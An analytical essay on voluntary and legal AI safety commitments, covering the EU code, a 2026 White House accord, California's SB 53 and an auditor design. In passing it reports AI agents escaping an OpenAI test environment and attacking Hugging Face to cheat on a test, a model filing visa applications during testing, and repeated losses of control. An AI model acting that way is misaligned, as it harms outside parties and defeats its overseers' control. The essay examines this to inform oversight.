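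Customers see less of the results than the Commission does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could sign the code without publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The code can therefore improve a company's conduct without giving customers any new information they could use to reward it.

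### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. It asks each developer of frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
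- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts

The first layer responds to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models they were testing reached outside systems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

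Several signatories had taken a different view of the European code a year earlier.

| Company | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed in full | Signed |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | Signed through SpaceX, its owner |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not among the signatories | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed in full | Not among the signatories |

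The accord is most demanding for companies, such as Meta, that had not already accepted outside evaluation elsewhere. Much of it overlaps with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had promised in Europe, though the duty to report to an independent board committee goes further than those promises in shaping how a company runs itself.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also quotes him as saying that if people misuse the models, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies can pursue criminals who use AI, but the administration announced no way to enforce the accord against the companies themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) likewise found no stated consequences for a signatory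 that ignores it.

The companies can tell customers and investors that they have agreed to outside audits, and they received public credit before hiring an auditor. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. They also get the first chance to write the standards. Three months earlier, Cofone (2026) had warned in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, were increasingly setting the standards for their own systems.

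Most importantly, the companies face no new federal rule. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, *q* was low, so the government should have expected only modest promises. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

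Supporters can answer that the accord was quick. Congress had reached no agreement, and six competitors with very different views on safety accepted the same text. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". The accord also gives outsiders a fixed list of things to ask about, which the companies' separate frameworks do not.

### A large threat with nothing beneath it

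The government has power over AI companies that doesn't depend on the accord. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Those controls give AI companies some reason to keep the administration satisfied, whether or not the accord includes penalties.

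The administration has also started to warn companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the first action by the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told companies to report such incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

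However, the accord provides no penalty between a stern statement and the removal of a product. The government is unlikely to block a leading model because the company hired its auditor two months late or gave the auditor too little access, particularly if government agencies use the model. Modest, predictable penalties, such as a public notice of non-compliance followed by exclusion from new federal contracts, would be more credible. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year makes predictability more important, because companies may otherwise suspect that the government is punishing them for something else.

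Secrecy also weakens the arrangement. In August the administration and several companies discussed a voluntary framework for testing models, but the administration did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If outsiders cannot see the standard, they cannot tell whether a company met it or whether officials treated its competitors the same way. The government may, however, have had security reasons for withholding some of the tests.

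### The deadlines

The accord originally contained no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls.

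The last date is less firm. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance. The deadlines don't specify when the auditors must finish or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. By New Year's Day, outsiders can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The board committees may then review compliance on or before the day those standards are due. Few auditors will have had time to report by then, so the first reviews will probably show whether each company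 has set up the right teams but not whether its controls work.

### What an outside auditor would need

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. The accord also does not specify who may act as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could both fulfil the accord with audits of very different quality. One might ask a specialist firm to attack its newest model for a month, while the other might pay a consultant to confirm that it has a written policy.

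Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in rules that require qualified auditors, but her concern is reasonable. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, adds that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. If the rules accept any auditor, companies have reason to choose a lax one, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to embarrass them.

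Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

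AI companies could copy much of that design. They could pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls could choose the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. Qualified AI evaluators are scarce, so random assignment may not be practical yet. At a minimum, the independent board committee, rather than the executives whose work is under review, could hire the auditor. US law has required something similar for the financial audits of listed companies since 2002, and it also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Desai points out the same conflict of interest in AI, where an evaluator may have helped design the controls it is judging.

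An independent auditor can still miss a great deal without access. It needs to test models before release, including versions without their usual safeguards, and to examine models the company uses only internally. It also needs logs of past incidents, private conversations with staff, and enough time. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4o in one week. Companies reasonably worry that an auditor with full access could expose trade secrets or even model weights. They can reduce that risk by having auditors work on company premises, using company equipment.

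The auditor also needs a standard that someone other than the company has set or approved. If a company's rule is to investigate suspicious behaviour by its models "promptly", an auditor can only confirm that the rule exists. If the rule is to investigate within 24 hours, the auditor can take 100 cases from the logs and count how many met the limit. The standard also has to cover results as well as procedures, as the chemical industry's experience with certificates suggests. An AI company could investigate every alert on time while its software missed most of the dangerous behaviour. An auditor could test for this by planting known examples and counting how many the software detects.

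Finally, customers can reward a good audit only if the company publishes enough of it. Desai asks for reports that state their scope, limitations and main findings. A useful summary would also name the auditor and whoever appointed and paid it, list what the company refused to show, and record whether the company had fixed earlier problems. The company could keep details of its security in a confidential version for the government. The auditor would have to write or approve the public summary so that the company could not present only the favourable parts.

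Each signatory could show that it is serious before the first audit takes place. By 31 December, it could publish the terms on which it has hired its auditor, including the systems covered, the level of access and the auditor's right to publish. This would do little harm to a company that had agreed to a thorough audit, but would embarrass a company that had bought a narrow one.

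## What happens when the law binds companies to their own promises?

Companies that ignore the White House accord face no stated penalty, but California has made the same kind of promise enforceable. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company decides what to promise, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises.

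### What SB 53 asks of a company

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a safety framework only from large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold for the most capable models. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

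The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself falls outside the definition, even if its developer was careless.

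A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it seldom uses any.

With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of the risk assessments done under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part, which it can include in its system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

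SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking the promises in their frameworks, but they remain free to weaken or withdraw those promises first. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so outsiders could learn about a weaker rule a month after it took effect. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been in a framework under SB 53, the company could have dropped it much as it did.

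### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public doesn't see these reports, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that leaves out names, so customers will learn roughly how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

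The act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Employees who sue over retaliation need only show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

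These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protections also do not cover employees who go to journalists or to a watchdog such as the Midas Project, although such outsiders have made most of the public allegations so far.

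Only the attorney general can sue for fines under the act. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or does not follow its own framework. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a company that skips one promised test on four models may have committed one violation or four.

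### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws together as a de facto national framework, because Congress has passed nothing comparable.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
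| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main difference | First to bind companies to their frameworks | 72 hours to report an incident, and a state oversight office | Yearly audit by an independent third party |
| Who writes the safety rules | The company | The company | The company |

Illinois is the only state to require audits, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it. Under Illinois's staggered dates, companies have until 2028 to prepare for their first audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

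*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards. The audits should make broken promises easier to detect, but they don't make the promises better. A company with a short, undemanding framework will have an easier audit.

### Two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

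Anthropic said that the compliance document would meet legal requirements, while the voluntary policy would set out its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law. OpenAI said in a statement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. Both companies' reasons are sensible. A company may want to try an untested safeguard, or set a goal it might miss, without risking a fine each time. Regulators also need a stable text that covers what the statute requires.

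But the arrangement also rewards a company for promising less where the promise counts. Suppose that a company is considering a promise to run an extra safety test before every launch. It can earn goodwill by putting the promise in either document. Putting it in the enforceable one makes the promise more believable, which brings in additional business worth *b*. It also exposes the company to a penalty *F* if it fails to run the test, which happens with probability *m*, and if the state then finds out and acts, which happens with probability *d*. The company gains from binding itself only if

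*b* > *m* × *d* × *F*.

If the company has a 20% chance of missing the test, the state has a 50% chance of acting on a miss, and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000. A single large contract would justify taking that risk. If a breach would also bring lawsuits and bad publicity costing $100 million, the expected loss is about $10 million, and the company needs a much better reason to take the risk. Few customers know that there are two documents, so *b* may be close to zero. In that case, even a small penalty is enough to make the company leave the promise in the voluntary document.

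OpenAI's two documents don't fully fit this prediction. Its enforceable framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the voluntary Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI promises more on that risk in the enforceable document. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI has signed the European code of practice, which lists the same four risks, and companies have less freedom to promise little when someone else chooses which risks they cover.

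SB 53 can also apply to a voluntary policy. It bans frontier developers from making misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy qualifies, whatever the company calls it. No court has settled the question.

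### The missing risk tiers

In February 2026, The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the watchdog based this accusation on the safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The watchdog's second set of allegations, in September, concerned the newer, enforceable document.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model on the four kinds of risk and place it in a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released three models after publishing the framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project therefore accused the company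 of at least three violations.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the framework's highest level.

OpenAI's best defence is that the two frameworks describe the same work in different words. It may also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. Neither defence fully answers the complaint. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results, so an unpublished tier could still be a violation. And if the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, other assessments under it can't substitute for one. OpenAI's position is much stronger on cyberattacks, where it published a rating that any reader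 would understand.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". That makes this accusation easier to check than most earlier ones, because anyone can compare the framework with the system cards without knowing how OpenAI ran its tests.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. But his case arose from a hack in July, and the complaint's title page cites two older laws rather than SB 53.

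### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of OpenAI's test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

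OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table suggests why the attack fell outside them.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
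|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to, alters or steals model weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Arguable |

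The fourth kind comes closest, because the agents got past OpenAI's controls. But somebody would have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI itself, and that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. The act also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 has some rules for models that are still in testing. A company's framework has to explain how it manages internal use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight, and the company could be fined for not following that explanation. The law's incident reporting has a gap, because what must be reported depends mostly on how much harm a model has already done. A model that escapes and steals data might reveal a serious weakness before anyone is hurt, but the company would not have to tell the state.

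European law may be stricter. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, though he warns that future incidents might fall outside its rules too.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no other major AI company had asked for changes to the law. The request could help both the public and OpenAI. OpenAI said that its own stronger controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity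 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that smaller competitors would struggle to absorb such costs.

### The lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

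The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents acting together over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed weeks of warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

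The title page lists California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. The older laws also cover conduct that SB 53 leaves out. For example, Bonta can argue that OpenAI misled its customers without showing that 50 people were at risk.

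Broken promises are central to the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have recognised. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own within days. Although it answers the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, it doesn't address the charge that the company misdescribed its precautions.

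### Thirteen minutes of revenue

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, the money it took in over a little more than 13 minutes would cover the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

The table extends the calculation to the missing risk tiers and to the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It assumes that OpenAI takes in $40 billion a year, four times its third-quarter revenue.

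| Penalty | Amount | Time for OpenAI to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Three violations, one for each model without tiers | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| Twelve violations, one for each missing tier | $12 million | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Maximum fine under the EU's AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

A fine deters a company only from breaches that save it less than it expects to pay. Suppose finishing a promised assessment would delay a launch by a week and cost OpenAI 1% of a week's revenue, or about $7.6 million. Even if the state caught every breach and imposed the maximum fine of $1 million, the company would save $6.6 million by launching on time. If the state caught and fined it only 30% of the time, the expected fine would be $300,000, or about four minutes of revenue.

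If a company cared only about the fine, SB 53 would therefore make it keep promises that cost almost nothing, such as publishing a document that already exists. The law would do little to make it keep a promise to hold back a valuable model.

A false safety claim could cost an AI company far more under California's unfair competition law than under SB 53. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, and courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Courts could calculate penalties similarly for an AI company that made a false safety claim to millions of users, though judges have wide discretion over the amount.

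A breach can also provide evidence for a private lawsuit. Private citizens cannot collect SB 53's fines, but a company harmed by an escaped model could use the developer's own framework to show which precautions the developer considered reasonable. Investors in a listed company can sue if it misled them about a serious risk. A court can also order a company to change how it tests its models, which may cost more than any fine.

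The attorney general has also obtained promises directly. His office negotiated with OpenAI for a year and a half over its 2025 change of corporate structure, and secured concessions that ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A company will find it harder to rewrite a promise it made to a regulator in return for something it wanted than a promise it made in its own policy.

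An official finding that a company broke its own rules would give customers a fact to act on and legislators a reason to pass stricter laws. This could be the strongest deterrent, but only if the state brings a case and publishes the result. Unproven allegations by a watchdog are less persuasive, and confidential incident reports don't influence the public because the public can't see them.

### When a broken promise is deception

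Consumer-protection law applied to companies' promises long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In 2014 it used this power against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages disappeared for good even though recipients had simple ways to save them.

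The commission has applied the same rule to AI products. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and against Evolv, which it accused of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in places such as schools. Those cases concerned what a product could do, so a case against a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework would be new. The commission has been investigating such developers, and Duball mentions reports at the end of September 2026 that it was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and others.

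Companies often pay little in a first case because the FTC usually can't fine them for an initial deception. It can obtain an order that binds the company for years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. For a company that makes doubtful safety claims, the main risk of a first case is therefore an order that makes its loose promises binding.

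State officials can use similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT, alleging deceptive and unfair trade practices among other claims (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe".

Deception law suits some safety promises better than others. If a company says "we monitor every test" but doesn't, the statement is false when the company makes it. A promise about future models is harder to attack because a company can mean it sincerely and later change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so a regulator would need evidence that the company never intended to keep the pledge, or that it kept advertising the pledge after dropping it.

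The law gives companies another reason to be vague. Courts generally treat boasts like "safety is at the heart of our work" as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, but a regulator can disprove a company's claim that it tests every model for 20 days. SB 53 leaves large developers less room to be vague by requiring them to address particular subjects, but it does not say how precise they must be.

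### Trust the company, then verify

SB 53's supporters have an answer to the complaint that companies write their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts with a dilemma. If legislators write detailed rules now, the rules may be wrong or soon out of date, but if they wait for better evidence, a serious accident may happen first.

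The proposed solution is to let companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, and to give public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The results would then inform later laws. A company can replace its tests immediately, whereas a state that had mandated one set in 2023 would have had to replace it as models learned to recognise tests. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence, so a modest fine is a less serious flaw than it seems.

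Ziosi and the other contributors accept that further measures should follow the act. California still needs more people who can evaluate models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that speeds up its own development. After finishing their work on the report, several contributors moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports. The overlap between these groups may matter to readers.

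So far California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking them. Under SB 53, the state receives summaries that companies write themselves, but it has no right to test a model and no auditor. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. If that is accurate, the state struggled to get evidence even after a known incident, and it would have more trouble checking a company that had shown no sign of a problem. From 2028, the Illinois audits could provide some of the missing verification.

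### Letting somebody else write the standard

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private regulators write the detailed rules for AI companies, instead of the companies or the government. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license the regulators. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would write the rules, inspect their clients and compete to reach the required result at the lowest cost. The government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

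Under this system, a company could no longer write itself a lenient standard. It could still look for a lenient regulator, just as a company under the White House accord can look for a lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence and its income.

That works best for harms that happen often enough to count. A state could compare the crash rates of driverless cars under two private regulators within a year or so, but catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. Suppose that the clients of one regulator together have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of another have a 1 in 500 chance, which is four times as high. Over ten years, there is a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe under the first regulator and a 98% chance of none under the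 second, so the government would almost certainly see two perfect records.

The government would have to measure something more frequent instead, such as the share of simulated attacks that a company's safeguards stop, or how often models escape from testing. Choosing good measures requires the kind of evidence that SB 53 is supposed to produce, so the two approaches are less opposed than they appear. But California would need to hear about events like the Hugging Face attack before it could count them.

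A legislature could also fix the weakest part of SB 53 without creating a new industry of regulators. It could list the risks that every framework must assess, require companies to publish a rating for each, and make them announce a weaker rule before it takes effect. Companies could still choose their methods and promise more in a voluntary policy. They would gain less from keeping that policy separate from the enforceable framework, because they could no longer leave an awkward risk out of the framework, and a missing rating would be a breach whatever they had promised.

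## Does rewarding voluntary promises delay legislation?

Legislators are more likely to strengthen laws such as SB 53 if the public thinks this is necessary, and voluntary promises may persuade people that it isn't. This is the most serious version of the image objection, because it applies even to a sincere company that keeps its word. A promise binds only the company that makes it, and the company can withdraw it later. If customers and officials are so pleased with the promise that a legislature drops a bill covering every company, the public may end up less safe than if nobody had promised anything. Researchers call this effect crowding out.

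### Voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested for crowding out among three groups that often press for environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. Some of the activists were members, donors or email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and completed 2,374 surveys in late 2013. Others had signed an online petition on climate change.

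*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, gives the wording of questions on six issues, four of which appear below. People first said whether the government should impose a strict rule. They then answered again, supposing that companies had voluntarily done something less drastic. This voluntary step was either "deep" or "shallow", and either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

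| Issue | Strict rule | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic packaging | Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Fuel efficiency | 60 miles per gallon for all new cars | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Bluefin tuna | Ban sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
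| Insecticides that may harm bees | Ban them | Train farmers to use them safely | Also refuse to sell them for crops that attract bees |

All three groups became less interested in strict rules when they considered fairly modest voluntary programmes. In simulations reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when every company took a shallow step, and in 4% when every company took a deep one. These are percentages of simulated cases, so they can make the change in opinion look larger than it was. For example, if support for a ban falls from 52% to 48%, the winning side changes although only four people in a hundred have changed their minds.

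The number of companies that joined mattered more than what they did. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that people responded "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. In the published article, they said more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them joined.

People who lose interest in a ban may have good reason, since banning plastic would achieve less if every container already had 70% recycled content. But 30% recycled content leaves much more of the problem unsolved, and it still produced most of the loss of interest. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". On this evidence, a joint pledge such as the White House accord is more likely to crowd out legislation than one company's safety framework is, even if the framework is more demanding.

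### When corporate action raises support for law

Corporate action could also increase public support for legislation. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of McDonald's deciding to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Its customers might conclude that the market is dealing with the problem, or they might become more willing to support a law against cages.

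In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of how people respond when companies adopt politically disputed practices. They found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depends on people's politics. Later researchers describe the increase as moderate and concentrated among conservatives, possibly because people who usually distrust regulation find it more acceptable once a large business has shown it can operate under the requirement. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

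The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would extend a company's own practice to everyone else. After one restaurant chain gives up caged eggs, such a law would still change what other chains do. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step, and found the strongest effect when every company had taken that step. A voluntary promise may therefore increase support for a law that copies it and reduce support for one that demands more. For AI, that would mean more support for requiring every developer to publish a safety framework, and possibly less for giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous launch.

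Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, doubt that either effect is large. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using companies' real publicity. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before considering a bottle-deposit law. Reading the pledges did not significantly change support for the law. It improved Coca-Cola's image, but did not make the company more persuasive when it argued for or against the law.

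In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues used the insecticides for which the earlier research had found the strongest crowding out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. They were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support for regulation. This was largely offset by the higher support associated with another belief, that Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules.

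Kim and colleagues also repeated the original test, in which the whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result.

Reading about a company's good works therefore probably doesn't turn many voters against regulation. How activists and officials respond is less certain, because Kim and colleagues tested only the general public. They say their results provide little evidence on whether voluntary action helps companies lobby regulators, or leads campaigners to spend their time on companies instead of legislatures. Those effects could matter more for AI, where a few legislators and officials can decide whether a bill advances.

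### When the public gains from avoiding a law

Voluntary promises that crowd out legislation don't always leave the public worse off, because passing a law takes time and money. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worth campaigning for regulation.

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and the campaign for it would cost $30 million, leaving a net gain of $70 million. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth $75 million, a law would add only $25 million, less than the campaign would cost. The public then has no reason to campaign, and is $5 million better off than if it had campaigned and won. The companies also benefit if the voluntary measures cost them less than fighting the campaign and obeying the law. If they offered only $60 million of protection,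 the law would add $40 million and the campaign would go ahead.

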